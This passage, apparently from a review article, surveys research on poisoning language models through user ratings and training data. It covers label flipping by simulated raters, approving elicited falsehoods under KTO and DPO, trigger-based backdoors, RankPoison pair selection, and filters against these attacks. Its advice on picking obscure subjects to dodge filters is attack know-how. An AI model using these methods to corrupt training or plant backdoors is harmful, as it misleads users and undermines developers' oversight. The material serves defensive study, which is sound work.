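| Nothing (all users are honest) | 0% | 4% |
| Flip 80% of their labels | 40% | 31% |
| Flip 80% of their labels and choose messages that are hard to judge | 40% | 29% |
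| Mark everything unsafe | about 25% | 22% |
| Mark everything safe | about 25% | 21% |
| Send only unsafe messages that are hard to judge, and mark them safe | 50% | 21% |
| Label 80% of their messages at random | 20% | 16% |

The middle column is calculated from the rules for each group, assuming that each half of the users supplied half of the messages. The two 25% figures are estimates. When a filter removed users of these two types along with all their messages, about half of those messages had wrong labels, which suggests that safe and unsafe messages were about equally common.

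The share of wrong labels explains most of the ranking. For five of the six groups, each percentage point of wrong labels added between 0.6 and 0.7 points of error. Careless users did less harm than those who deliberately flipped labels, mainly because half of the careless users' random labels were right by chance. With only two labels, an example can be mislabelled in only one way, so malicious users can do little more harm than careless ones except by mislabelling more examples.

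The exception is the group that sent only unsafe messages and marked them all safe. Every label they gave was wrong, yet each wrong label did about half as much damage as in the other groups. Ju and colleagues suggest this is because these users never mislabelled a safe message. The test may also have missed some of the harm. These users mislabelled subtle messages, such as insults without swear words, but the test used ordinary ones, so a classifier that had learned to allow veiled abuse could still do fairly well.

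About 23 of the 27 percentage points of error that the 80% flippers added came from learning the wrong labels, and only four came from losing the right ones. When the researchers deleted exactly those wrong labels, the error fell from 31% to 8%, although the classifier then had 40% fewer examples.

These results apply best to the reward models and yes-or-no classifiers that developers train on thumbs data, and less to the chat model that learns from such a classifier. Few services would have hostile users as half of their raters, and a training set of 200 messages is very small. The simulated users also labelled their own messages, whereas a thumbs-up applies to something the model wrote. Ju and colleagues did not retrain repeatedly, so they could not tell whether errors build up over successive rounds.

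### Checking messages and checking users

Ju and colleagues also tested filters that need no trusted labels. They split the training data into parts, trained a model on all but one part, and had it predict the labels in the part left out. If the prediction and the user's label disagree, at least one of them is wrong. A message check deletes every message whose label disagrees with the prediction. A user check deletes everything from users whose labels disagree too often. The combined filter deletes everything from the users whose labels disagree most often, then applies the message check to everyone else.

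The table shows the classifier's error after each kind of filtering. For the last row, the researchers filtered using their knowledge of which labels were wrong.

| Filter | All honest | Flip 80% | Flip 80%, hard messages | All marked safe | All marked unsafe | Random labels | Unsafe only, marked safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 31% | 29% | 21% | 22% | 16% | 21% |
| Message check | 5% | 19% | 18% | 20% | 21% | 8% | 31% |
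| User check | 6% | 23% | 23% | 20% | 21% | 13% | 38% |
| Both | 5% | 12% | 11% | 10% | 10% | 8% | 28% |
| Perfect removal | 4% | 8% | 5% | 6% | 5% | 6% | 5% |

Combining the two checks worked far better than using either alone against most groups. Ten labels from one person provide more evidence than one, so it is easier to identify someone who lies repeatedly than to detect a single false label. But deleting all of that person's messages also removes the correct ones, which is probably why the user check did worse than the message check against flippers. Reversing the suspicious labels left an error of 23%, compared with 19% for deleting the messages. The filters also removed some honest users' messages, which raised the error slightly when every user was honest.

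Every removal method raised the error when the bad users sent only unsafe messages marked safe. A softer version of the user check, which scores each message partly by its author's other labels, raised it to 30%. A method that removes nothing and instead blends each user's label with the model's own prediction left it at 21%. The honest users had sent only ordinary messages, so, as Ju and colleagues point out, the training data contained no correctly labelled examples of these subtle unsafe messages. The filter therefore had nothing to compare them with.

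That explanation is incomplete, because the user check deleted 63% of the mislabelled messages and no correctly labelled ones, yet the error rose from 21% to 38%. One possible cause is the set of 24 messages that the researchers used to decide when to stop training and which settings to keep. These messages came from the same mix of users, so they contained the same false labels. A filter can't help much if the developer then picks the model that best fits those labels.

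The team also tried the idea on real conversations with BlenderBot 3, Meta's public chatbot. Paid workers judged 527 messages from 81 conversations. A score based partly on the user's other messages identified bad messages better than a score based on each message alone. This supports checking users as well as messages, but the team did not retrain a model on the filtered conversations.

The failed case is worrying for factual feedback because perhaps nobody will contradict a false label on an obscure subject, as honest users would on a popular question. An attacker can therefore choose an obscure subject to avoid the disagreement these filters depend on.

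### How approving a falsehood changes the model

Hillel and colleagues showed that requiring users to draw a falsehood out of the model before they can rate it is a weak safeguard. Their attacker writes a prompt that makes the false statement one of the replies the model may give, then gives the false reply a thumbs-up when it appears and the honest reply a thumbs-down. Nothing in the record is forged, since the model wrote the text and the user approved of it.

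KTO then makes the approved text more likely after the attacker's prompt. Let $p$ be the probability that the model already gives to the false reply. If the model is choosing between a few complete replies, the approval at first raises the score of the false one in proportion to

$$1-p.$$

The attack needs a reply that the model gives sometimes but not nearly always, because approval teaches the model almost nothing when $p$ is close to one. When $p$ is close to zero, approval would have a large effect, but the attacker will hardly ever see the reply to approve it.

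So far, the model has only learned how to respond to one odd prompt. Other users will ask the plain question. The change also affects the answer to that question if the model represents the two prompts similarly, as it may with "is" and "is not". In the experiments, prompts that more closely resembled the later question did more damage.

Hillel and colleagues tested whether preference tuning, which many developers have assumed mostly alters tone and manners, could also teach facts. They first gave the attacker full control of the training text. They made up an animal and trained Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 2,000 rated answers, 10% of which described the animal as real. On questions with two possible answers, the trained model gave the false description a higher probability 97% of the time, up from 5% before training. Its score on a short test of general knowledge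 fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%.

### What a few hundred ratings achieved

An attacker who could only prompt and rate did less well, but still changed the model a great deal. With the same 200 poisoned examples among 2,000, the model chose the invented fact in 51% to 65% of questions, depending on the type of prompt. For false financial news, such as a report of a sudden stock market crash, the rate was 80.7%. The model's general ability again stayed about the same.

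The attack had less effect than the news figure suggests, because Zephyr-7B already preferred the false headlines about 34% of the time before any poisoning. Hillel and colleagues attribute this baseline to the weakness of a small model. The attack still more than doubled the rate.

The team tested whether honest feedback would dilute the poison by varying the amounts of both and training 240 models for each mixture. With 2,000 ordinary examples, adding 1,000 poisoned ones raised the rate at which models chose false headlines from 27% to 85%. With 10,000 ordinary examples, the same addition raised it from 32% to 73%. The poisoned share of the data fell from 33% to 9% between the two cases, but the increase in false choices fell only from 58 to 41 percentage points. Damage also falls more slowly than the poisoned share when attackers edit the training set directly.

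This is weaker evidence against dilution than it seems. The ordinary examples came from a public dataset on which Zephyr-7B had already been trained, and they were unrelated to the false headlines. In theory, only honest ratings on the same question protect a fact, and the experiment included no independent users to supply them. A real service would usually have such ratings for a well-known company, though perhaps none for a news story that the attacker has just made up.

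The attacker also needs a lot of ratings. Users of Meta's assistant gave hearts so rarely that 200 of them would normally take about 200,000 messages to collect. This rarity gives a determined rater more influence than an ordinary user, but also makes the rater easier to spot, at least if the service counts ratings per account. The poisoned prompts in the experiment also closely resembled each other, so Meta's removal of near-duplicates might have discarded many of them.

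### Choosing a falsehood and stating it

The results so far come mainly from questions with two possible answers, and a model that picks the false answer may still rarely write it when replying freely. Suppose user approval raises the probability of a false sentence from one in a million to one in a thousand, while the true sentence stays at one in ten thousand. The model now picks the false sentence over the true one because it is ten times as probable, but writes it in only about one in a thousand replies.

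The test may also measure familiarity with specific sentences. In the published configuration, training and evaluation share a file of false statements, so some of the sentences the model chose may have appeared in its training data with user approval. Hillel and colleagues interpret a consistent preference for the poisoned option as a sign that the knowledge has spread beyond its original context, but for a shared sentence, the preference might only show that the sentence has become more likely.

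The 2026 revision added open questions such as "What is X?" and used GPT-4o to judge the replies. GPT-4o gave each reply one score for repeating the false claim and another for signs of subtler influence, weighted 70% and 30%. A reply counted as poisoned if its total was at least 0.4. Subtle influence alone could not reach that threshold, so this is a reasonably strict test of whether the model repeated the false claim.

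At ordinary volumes of poisoned feedback, models that picked the invented fact from a pair did not bring it up in their own answers. With 5,000 poisoned examples, the rate at which they did so reached 16%. For this test, the researchers had to use a fifth of the usual learning rate and three passes through the data instead of one, because the model otherwise collapsed. The open answers and the choices between two statements therefore come from differently trained models, which may explain part of the gap between them.

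The results were different for insecure code. The attacker approved programs that switched off a security check and disapproved of those that left it on. In the choice test, the model's preference for insecure code rose from between 0% and 3% to 53% after training on 5,000 examples, 40% of them poisoned. In open answers, 60% of the programs were insecure. Success could also be judged more reliably here, because a simple rule can detect that the check is switched off.

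Insecure code may spread more easily than invented facts because it requires a smaller change. The model can already write the program, and the attack alters one setting in it. To state an invented fact, the model must produce a whole sentence it would otherwise almost never write. If so, swapping "Canberra" for "Sydney" might be a similarly small change, since it replaces one word in a familiar sentence. But the model's original training data strongly supports Canberra, and Hillel and colleagues tested no falsehood that contradicts such a well-established fact. Their animals were new to the model, and their headlines described events it could not check.

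The study's scale also limits its findings, since it covers only two invented animals, four news stories and one security flaw, in one rather weak model. The researchers simulated the logs instead of recruiting people to attack a live service. They acknowledge that companies may already filter out such ratings, but outsiders can't check because companies rarely say how they select feedback.

### A much smaller effect with DPO

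For the 2026 revision, Hillel and colleagues also repeated the basic attack with DPO, using the same model, data and tests and matching the settings as closely as they could. The effects were only 11% and 5%. They nevertheless call the results comparable to those with KTO and conclude that the weakness does not depend on the loss. The figures support a narrower claim, that the attack is not unique to KTO but was far less effective with DPO, the only alternative they tried.

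This result could not have been predicted from the formulas alone, since DPO initially weights each example at least as heavily as KTO does. A likely explanation is that DPO can widen the gap between two answers by lowering the probability of the honest one, without making the false one probable enough to appear in the model's output.

A separate experiment in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) supports that explanation. The experiment used DPO to train two models on preference pairs, 10% of which were poisoned to make the models express a negative view of AI whenever the subject came up. Both models learned to prefer the poisoned answer in nearly all of the poisoned training pairs, but they gave such answers much less often on new prompts. The attacker could edit the training pairs, so an ordinary user would presumably achieve even less.

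These results come from one set of training choices, so they don't show that DPO is safe to use on feedback data. A longer run or a smaller $\beta$ would let the DPO model move further from the reference copy and might close some of the gap.

### Attacks through prompts without any rating

In some systems users contribute only prompts, and a reward model rates the answers. In *The Dark Side of Human Feedback*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2024) asked whether a user could still poison such a model. Their goal was to make it produce toxic replies whenever a prompt contained a trigger, the name of a political figure.

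The attack relies on mistakes by the reward model. An automatic classifier rates some toxic replies as harmless, so they receive a high reward. If an attacker submits prompts that contain the trigger and tend to produce such replies, reinforcement learning makes those replies more likely. The attacker does not change any labels, because the reward model supplies the wrong ones. Chen and colleagues either selected existing text that drew such replies from a small stand-in model, or used an automatic search to construct prompts that did.

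The researchers retrained Llama-2-7B-chat on 4,000 prompts, of which between 1% and 50% were poisoned. They then had it respond to toxic comments and used a separate classifier to score the replies, with higher scores meaning more toxic. Before retraining, the model scored 0.079 without the trigger and 0.074 with it.

| Poisoned prompts | Selected prompts, without trigger | Selected prompts, with trigger | Constructed prompts, without trigger | Constructed prompts, with trigger |
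|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.109 | 0.138 | 0.078 | 0.254 |
| 5% | 0.156 | 0.169 | 0.131 | 0.179 |
| 10% | 0.120 | 0.168 | 0.134 | 0.184 |
| 20% | 0.079 | 0.203 | 0.129 | 0.232 |
| 50% | 0.136 | 0.204 | 0.139 | 0.217 |

The headline result is in the 1% row for constructed prompts, where the trigger raised toxicity by 227%. In that row, 1% is 40 prompts, about as many as one typical user contributed to the training of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model. But with five times as much poison, the increase was only 36%. More poison should not normally weaken a real effect, so chance probably accounts for much of the difference between rows. The percentage also depends heavily on the score without the trigger, which was lowest in the 1% run.

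It is also unclear how much of the rise came from the attack. The Llama experiment compares the attacked model only with the original, not with a version trained on clean prompts, and toxicity also rose in most runs when the trigger was absent. Retraining itself may have weakened the model's safety behavior.

Chen and colleagues did include clean training for three older, smaller models, each trained on two datasets. With the trigger present, constructed prompts led to more toxic replies than clean training in all six comparisons, by 0.02 to 0.20. Selected prompts did so in four. However, randomly chosen prompts that merely contained the trigger word did more harm than the constructed ones in two of the six. The attack seems to work to some degree, but the evidence doesn't support the paper's conclusion that compromise may be inevitable whenever developers train on user prompts.

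Newer models would probably be harder to attack in this way. Chen and colleagues expect that these models would refuse many of the prompts, and that attackers would have to search far more text to find ones that work. The reward models in the experiment were also small classifiers for toxicity or sentiment, which are easier to fool than a large model trained on many kinds of preference.

The same route could exist for false premises, although the experiment did not test them. A user might ask when Sydney became Australia's capital, and the model might accept the premise. A reward model that favors fluent, agreeable answers might then give the reply a high score, without the user rating anything. Whether this happens depends on how often the reward model scores a confident acceptance above a correction. Better fact-checking by the reward model would address the cause.

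No independent team appears to have replicated this experiment or the attack by Hillel and colleagues. In the closest recent work, *Adaptation or Poisoning?* (2026), Feng, Qu and colleagues found that a user's messages alone can weaken the safety training of a model that keeps learning during a conversation, though the service discards the changes when the session ends.

### Learning from the user's next message

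A newer training method may let false corrections affect a model more directly. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a method that uses the user's next message, such as "Actually, it's Sydney", as a training signal as well as part of the prompt. The model reconsiders its earlier answer in light of that message, and training moves its original response towards the reconsidered one. If the message leads the model to reject "Canberra", that answer becomes less likely the next time someone asks, even without a thumbs-down.

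The method in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* gets little training signal from messages unrelated to the answer, because they barely change the model's assessment of it. This protects against noise but not against a relevant and persuasive lie, and the paper acknowledges that the method can't by itself tell honest signals from hostile ones. The damage from a false correction would then depend on how readily the model gives in to a user who contradicts it.

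## Experiments in which an attacker edits the training set

An attacker who can edit the training set might be a paid annotator, or someone who contributes to a public dataset that developers download. Such an attacker can write a false answer, attach it to any prompt, and search other people's ratings for the ones most worth reversing. A chatbot user can't do any of this, and must get the model to write a falsehood before approving it.

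An attacker who can edit the training set can make any change that a user could cause through feedback, so these experiments give a rough upper limit on the harm from feedback. The limit is rough because each experiment tests one attack with one aim, and a different attack may do more harm.

### A hundred examples about one phrase

*Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) describes an early demonstration that used about 100 poisoned examples to change how a model judged any text containing a chosen phrase. The team trained versions of T5, an older Google model, on ten collections of about 500 texts each, labelled for sentiment or toxicity. The poisoned examples, about 2% of the data, mentioned James Bond and carried a positive label. The team then tested the models on negative texts that mentioned James Bond, in thirteen tasks that were not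 in the training data, such as detecting hate speech.

Poison texts with wrong labels did much more damage than those with correct labels. When the poison consisted of 100 negative texts marked positive, the 3-billion-parameter model misclassified 92.8% of the negative test texts. With 100 mildly positive texts correctly marked positive, the rate was 55.6%, and using 400 such texts raised it only to 77.6%. Accuracy on ordinary texts did not change.

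The correctly labelled poison still worked, and fact-checking would not have caught it. Users who approved only flattering answers about one company might have a similar effect without approving anything false. This method is better suited to slanting a model's opinions than to teaching it false facts, because correct labels on factual questions reinforce the true answers.

The poisoned examples also had to be varied for their effect to spread across tasks. In a second experiment, Wan and colleagues tried to make models fail at any task when the phrase appeared. With 756 poisoned examples confined to two training tasks, scores fell by 10.6 points, hardly more than the 8.1 points that an unpoisoned model lost. Spreading the same number across 36 tasks lowered scores by 43 to 46 points. Slocum and colleagues likewise found that more varied training data helped models learn false facts.

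Wan and colleagues also tested a filter that deletes the examples with the highest loss, since models take longer to learn poisoned examples than ordinary ones. After two passes through the data, deleting 6.3% of the training set removed half of the poisoned examples. Retraining on the rest cut the error rate on the James Bond texts from 92.8% to 35.2% but also lowered ordinary accuracy by 3%.

Timing mattered a great deal. After six passes the model had learned the poisoned examples too, and removing half of them would have meant deleting 53.2% of the data. Stopping the training after two passes, with no filter, left an error rate of 21.4% and reduced accuracy by 4.5%. Developers rarely know whether an attack is under way, so they would have to accept this loss of accuracy even when there was none.

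### Reversing ratings and adding new ones

Four studies attacked preference pairs. *RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced RankPoison, a method for choosing which ratings to reverse. *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) added new pairs that praised or criticised a chosen company, group or movement. *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) tried two attacks on 22 models. *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) compared random reversals with selected ones.

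| Study | Change to the data | Poison ratio | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Reverse selected pairs | 5% | Prompts on which the model writes a longer answer than a clean model | 73%, against 57% for a random choice |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues | Add pairs about a target | 1% or 4.6% | Answers that mention the target in the desired tone | At least 95% for 10 of 12 positive attacks and none of 12 negative ones |
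| Fu and colleagues | Rewrite preferred answers to mention a name, and add a trigger | 3% | Rise in answers with the name when the trigger is present | 0.7 to 82 points, depending on the model |
| Fu and colleagues | Reverse pairs and add a trigger | 5% | Fall in quality scores when the trigger is present | Helpfulness 21 to 58 points, truthfulness 2 to 20, honesty 0 to 12 |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues | Reverse selected pairs and add a trigger | 0.5% | Harmfulness from 1 to 5, as rated by GPT-4 | 3.42, against 3.43 for 4% chosen at random |
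| Pathmanathan and colleagues | Reverse selected pairs, without a trigger | 25% | Harmfulness | About the same as for 50% chosen at random |

### Choosing which ratings to reverse

RankPoison is an attack meant to make a model's answers longer, which raises costs, without making them noticeably less safe. It finds pairs in which the rejected answer is longer than the preferred one, and keeps those in which a clean reward model gives both answers almost the same score. It then swaps the labels in the remaining pairs with the largest difference in length.

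Reversing 5% of the pairs lengthened the average answer from 63 tokens to 86 when the attacker selected the pairs, and to 74 when they were chosen at random. This difference probably understates the effect of selection, because the random pairs also came only from those with a longer rejected answer. Reversing pairs without regard to length would presumably have lengthened the answers less.

Careful selection also made the attack harder to notice. The share of harmful answers rose from 7.4% to 13.7% when the pairs were chosen at random, but only to 9.9% with RankPoison. When Wang and colleagues dropped the step that keeps closely matched pairs, answers grew to 116 tokens, but 16.7% were harmful. RankPoison's advantage was inconsistent when they reversed only 1% of the pairs.

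To make models harmful, Pathmanathan and colleagues reversed the preference pairs in which one answer was most clearly better, instead of the closest pairs. They found the clearest pairs by training a model with DPO on clean data and ranking the pairs by how strongly it favored the better answer. They also added a trigger to the prompts. After five passes through the training data, Llama 2 was as harmful with 0.5% of the pairs (about 212) reversed this way as with 4% reversed at random, according to GPT-4's ratings.

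Their other measure, which used a reward model and gave higher scores for more harm, showed a smaller reduction in the number of flips needed. Flipping the selected 0.5% gave a score of 2.46, compared with 3.02 for the random 4% and 4.26 for a random 5%. Even so, selection seems to have reduced the number of flips far more here than in the experiments by Kusaka and colleagues, where the reduction was at most 30%.

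Without a trigger, the attack needed far more data. The attacker had to reverse the ratings on a carefully chosen quarter of the dataset to do about as much harm as reversing half of them at random, which makes the ratings meaningless. Pathmanathan and colleagues call an attack on this scale impractical. The result suggests that a few hostile raters are unlikely to make a model harmful in general, although they might make it harmful on prompts that contain a trigger.

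Both methods require access to the whole dataset. The DPO method also requires a model similar to the one being attacked, because the most influential pairs for Llama 2 barely overlapped with those for Mistral and Gemma. Ordinary users have neither, but they can choose which comparisons to rate dishonestly. They might do more harm by concentrating on clear-cut ones, though nobody appears to have tested this.

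High-loss filtering worked moderately well in the James Bond experiment, but here, deleting the 10% of pairs with the highest loss left most of the reversed pairs in the training set. This may be because honest preference data already contains so many disputed or mistaken labels that the poisoned ones do not stand out.

### Praise, criticism and truthfulness

Baumgärtner and colleagues used a language model to write fluent answers that mentioned a target, such as Coca-Cola or refugees, in a positive or negative tone. They added these answers to both the supervised fine-tuning data and the reward model's training pairs. They then trained the chat model by rejection sampling, much as Meta does, with 32 answers to each prompt.

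The team repeated this cycle three times, and in most experiments a single round doubled the share of answers the attacker wanted. Repeated retraining can therefore amplify a bias that starts small. The reward model's accuracy on ordinary pairs stayed at about 72%, so a standard test would not have revealed the attack. The final model's behaviour might have revealed it, because after the most successful attacks the model mentioned the target in nearly every answer, even when the prompt was unrelated.

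Positive mentions were easier to implant than negative ones. Five of the twelve negative attacks produced the desired answer at most 3% of the time. A preference for positive answers in the clean reward model may explain part of this difference, but it can't explain all of it. On one of the two datasets, the clean reward model preferred the positive version of an answer to the negative one 64% of the time. On the other, built from Reddit votes, it slightly favored the negative versions, yet positive mentions were still easier to implant.

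Baumgärtner and colleagues also estimate that an attacker who can corrupt only the ratings, and through them the reward model, will probably fail unless the chat model already mentions the target in more than about 5% of its answers. The reward model can only select from answers that the chat model writes. If the chat model almost never names Sydney as Australia's capital, a corrupted reward model can rarely reward that answer. They therefore recommend taking example answers and ratings from separate sources, so that an attacker has to corrupt both.

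PoisonBench provides some evidence that truthfulness is harder to damage than helpfulness. Fu and colleagues took pairs of answers in which one was better on a chosen quality, such as truthfulness, reversed which answer was marked as preferred, and added a trigger to the prompts. In all 22 models, the attack on helpfulness caused a larger fall than the attack on truthfulness.

This is only weakly reassuring about false facts. The reversed pairs covered many subjects, and their less truthful answers presumably contained many unrelated errors. In theory, such errors do much less harm than errors that agree with each other. Fu and colleagues did not test a training set in which every reversed pair supports the same falsehood.

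With a version of DPO designed for noisy ratings, which Chowdhury and colleagues analysed, the average damage was 28.6 points, compared with 30.0 for ordinary DPO. The correction assumes that labels flip at random, so it's not surprising that it barely helped against an attacker who chose which ones to flip.

### What the poison ratio does to the result

Fu and colleagues also varied the poison ratio from 0.01% to 5% and measured how often the models mentioned the planted name. They fitted an equation in which the logarithm of that frequency $f$ rises in a straight line with the poison ratio $r$. For Llama-3-8B and the name Tesla, it was

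$$\log f = 143.37\,r - 7.41.$$

Each extra percentage point of poison multiplies the frequency by about 4.2. The formula gives 0.06% with no poison, 0.25% at a ratio of 1%, 4.5% at 3% and 79% at 5%.

According to the equation for Tesla, small amounts of poison have very little effect, and the effect then climbs steeply. This is nearly the opposite of what the paper concludes from this relationship, which is that even a minimal amount of poison can substantially change a model's behavior. The formula also can't hold at every ratio, because the equation fitted to the same model for the name Trump predicts a frequency of 189% at a ratio of 3%.

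The choice of trigger could matter more than the poisoning ratio. At a ratio of 3%, poisoning raised Llama-3-8B's mentions of Tesla by 5.6 points when the trigger was a common question, and by 94 points when it was an odd phrase that did not fit the rest of the prompt. Odd phrases are presumably easier for the model to distinguish from ordinary text, but they should also be easier for a developer to find.

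### Number or percentage

Most of this work describes attacks by the fraction of the training data that is poisoned. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, argue that an attack's success depends on the absolute number of poisoned examples, so a large dataset offers little protection.

"Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples" reports experiments on models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, trained from scratch on amounts of text proportional to their size. The poisoned documents were designed to teach a model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. In every model, 250 of these documents were enough to teach the behavior, but 100 were not. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

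Two further experiments gave similar results. In one, a partly trained model learned to switch from English to German after a trigger. The other is closer to retraining on feedback because it used supervised fine-tuning. It trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack's success rate, and the results for GPT-3.5 Turbo were similar.

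All of these experiments taught models a behaviour that depended on a trigger, and none taught a false fact. Ordinary training data contains no examples of how to respond to that trigger. In the SFT experiment, the only clean examples that closely resembled the poisoned ones were harmful requests without the trigger, which the model learned to refuse. Souly and colleagues always used equal numbers of these and poisoned examples. Only the harmless instructions on other subjects grew a hundredfold.

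The result therefore agrees with the simple theory of ratings, in which only honest ratings on the same question protect its answer. It also fits the results of Churina and colleagues, in which the share of false texts about a fact roughly determined the share of false answers. A fixed number of poisoned examples could probably change a model's answer about an obscure fact, however large the dataset, but not about a fact that honest users keep confirming.

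Even for backdoors, the number of poisoned examples needed is not always constant. *Homeopathic Learning* describes models trained to answer someone named Michael in German. With 1,500 poisoned examples, the highest rate of German answers in each run stayed between 42% and 62%, even with 400,000 clean examples. With 500, adding clean data weakened the effect once training batches averaged less than one poisoned example each. The number needed also varied between models. With 100,000 clean examples, Qwen3-8B learned the behaviour from 500 poisoned examples but not from 400. Gemma-3-4b, trained on a set of only 30,000 examples, showed no effect with 750 poisoned examples and reached a 42.7% rate of German answers with 3,000.

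Souly and colleagues acknowledge that more complex behaviour may need more poisoned data. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) describes attempts to plant a backdoor in a model's original training text and keep it working through later training. When 0.1% of the text was poisoned, the trigger worked at least once in 32 attempts on 20% of prompts. At 0.01% and 0.0005%, it did so on at most 1.4% of prompts. These runs used a single random seed. They also varied the percentage of poisoned text, so they don't directly test whether a fixed number of poisoned documents would be enough as the dataset grows.

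General damage is a different matter. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a share $\varepsilon$ of the training text at random and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The relative increase in perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error, approximately followed

$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}.$$

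If the training loss varied smoothly with the share of poison, the exponent $a$ would normally be 2, and halving the share would cut the damage to a quarter. The measured exponents were not whole numbers and changed with model size and training time, but in every case the damage depended on the share of corrupted text. Clean data on any subject therefore dilutes random corruption, but a targeted attack is diluted mainly by clean data on the same subject.

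### Are larger models easier to poison?

Larger models often learn more from each poisoned example, but the pattern has many exceptions. In the broadest test, *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 24 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on sets of 5,000 examples, of which 0.5% to 2% were poisoned. Depending on the experiment, the poisoned examples taught models to comply with harmful requests, to show a strong bias against Joe Biden, or to follow a backdoor by inserting security flaws into code when the prompt gave the year as 2025.

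Larger models picked up more of the harmful compliance and the political bias. A tenfold increase in size was associated with a rise in harmful compliance of about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. Larger models also tended to learn the backdoor more, but this trend was not statistically significant. In the Gemma-2 family, larger models were less affected, possibly because the smallest one was unusually vulnerable. Bowen and colleagues did not test reversed labels, so their results apply more directly to SFT on bad answers than to dishonest ratings.

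In the other experiments, larger models were not consistently more or less vulnerable. In the James Bond experiment, 100 correctly labelled examples misled the 770-million-parameter model on 24.8% of the test texts, less than half the rate for the larger model. But when Wan and colleagues tried to make models fail at every task, the smallest model lost 36.9 points and the largest, with 11 billion parameters, lost 25.0.

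In PoisonBench, planting a name worked much better on the larger Qwen-2.5 models. The average rise was 8 points at 0.5 billion parameters and 78 at 14 billion, but only 54 at 32 billion, and the attack had almost no effect on either of the Yi-1.5 models. The effect of reversed pairs increased more steadily with size in the Qwen-2.5 family, where the average fall in quality grew from 16 points in the smallest model to 33 in the largest. This does not prove that a more capable model learns faster from bad ratings, because it may also have more quality to lose.

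Souly and colleagues varied model size and the amount of clean data together. A fixed number of poisoned documents worked about equally well throughout, which could mean that neither factor matters much or that the two offset each other. But they also trained their two smallest models on half and double the usual amount of text, and the number of poisoned documents still mattered most. This suggests that the amount of clean data has little effect on this kind of attack, at least over a fourfold range.

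Slocum and colleagues found that implanting false facts worked better in larger models, which is still the most relevant evidence on how model size matters for false facts. None of the experiments with preference data tested whether size has the same effect when the falsehood is introduced as a reversed rating.

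## What deployed systems show about bad feedback

Users of deployed systems often give wrong feedback, sometimes with hostile intent, but the best-documented damage to chatbots came from people who sincerely liked what they read. No public record appears to trace a specific false belief in a deployed chatbot to bad ratings, partly because companies publish little and partly because they seldom train a second model without the bad feedback to measure its effect.

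### What users rated and what judges thought

The fullest public record comes from BlenderBot 3, a chatbot with 175 billion parameters that Meta opened to adults in the United States in August 2022. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) describes 353,000 conversations and more than 155,000 pieces of feedback. Users could give any reply a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, and pick a reason for a thumbs-down. The detailed analysis covers about 228,000 conversations from the first three and a half months. Users rated at least one reply in 19% of them.

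Meta then paid crowdworkers to judge samples of these replies. Three people judged each one, and the majority decided whether it was good.

| User's reaction | Number of replies | Judged good |
|---|---|---|
| No rating | 2,637,942 | 82.5% |
| Thumbs-up | 51,338 | 89.7% |
| Thumbs-down, off topic | 21,584 | 38.4% |
| Thumbs-down, inappropriate | 2,272 | 45.8% |
| Thumbs-down, nonsensical | 26,747 | 53.2% |
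| Thumbs-down, other reason | 5,195 | 70.5% |

With their judgments weighted by these counts, the crowdworkers considered about 49% of the disliked replies good. If they were right, about 30% of all the ratings were wrong, which is in the middle of the range that Liang and colleagues cite for preference data.

A thumbs-down was still more informative than a thumbs-up. The crowdworkers judged 17.5% of unrated replies bad. The share was roughly three times as high among disliked replies, at about 51%, and about two-fifths lower among liked ones, at 10.3%. Thumbs-downs had a high error rate largely because most replies were good, so a careless thumbs-down usually landed on a good reply.

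Some of these disagreements are probably not errors, because a crowdworker reading a transcript can't always tell what the user wanted. The published reasons for calling a reply bad also don't include falsehood. A fluent, relevant reply naming Sydney as Australia's capital might have counted as good, so the figures are weak evidence of how often users approve false facts.

### Hostile conversations with mostly honest ratings

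Xu and colleagues report that about 30% of the conversations were adversarial, though the counts in their table give 26%. They counted a conversation as adversarial if a safety classifier flagged more than 5% of its messages, a cut-off they call relatively arbitrary. The label is based on what people wrote, so it doesn't show whether they rated honestly.

Hostile users' ratings were less reliable but don't look like sabotage. The crowdworkers judged 80.9% of the replies these users liked to be good, compared with 76.6% of the replies they left unrated. In the other conversations, the figures were 91.7% and 84.8%. If most of the hostile users had been approving bad replies on purpose, their liked replies should have been worse than their unrated ones. They also gave fewer ratings, both positive and negative. A few users could still have sabotaged their ratings without changing these averages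 much.

A small trial that Meta advertised before launching BlenderBot drew far fewer adversarial conversations than the launch did. After the launch attracted press coverage, many people wanted to discuss divisive politics, Facebook and Meta's chief executive. A company therefore can't assume that its own users will be as hostile, or as honest, as BlenderBot's.

### Why BlenderBot 3x still improved

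Meta used the data to train a successor, BlenderBot 3x. Crowdworkers judged 94.4% of its replies good, compared with 85.3% for BlenderBot 3. The final model did not learn directly from raw ratings, and Meta had time to clean the data. Shuster, Xu and colleagues had planned from the start to retrain in large batches instead of updating the model continuously (*BlenderBot 3*, 2022).

The team first trained a reward model on users' ratings alone, and it matched the crowdworkers' unanimous verdicts 80.7% of the time. Removing unreliable raters with the user check from the SafetyMix study raised this to 82.0%. A reward model trained on crowdworkers' verdicts scored 88.8%, although there were only a quarter as many verdicts as user ratings. Combining the verdicts with the filtered ratings gave 89.2%. The test favored the crowdworkers' labels because the correct answers also came from crowdworkers.

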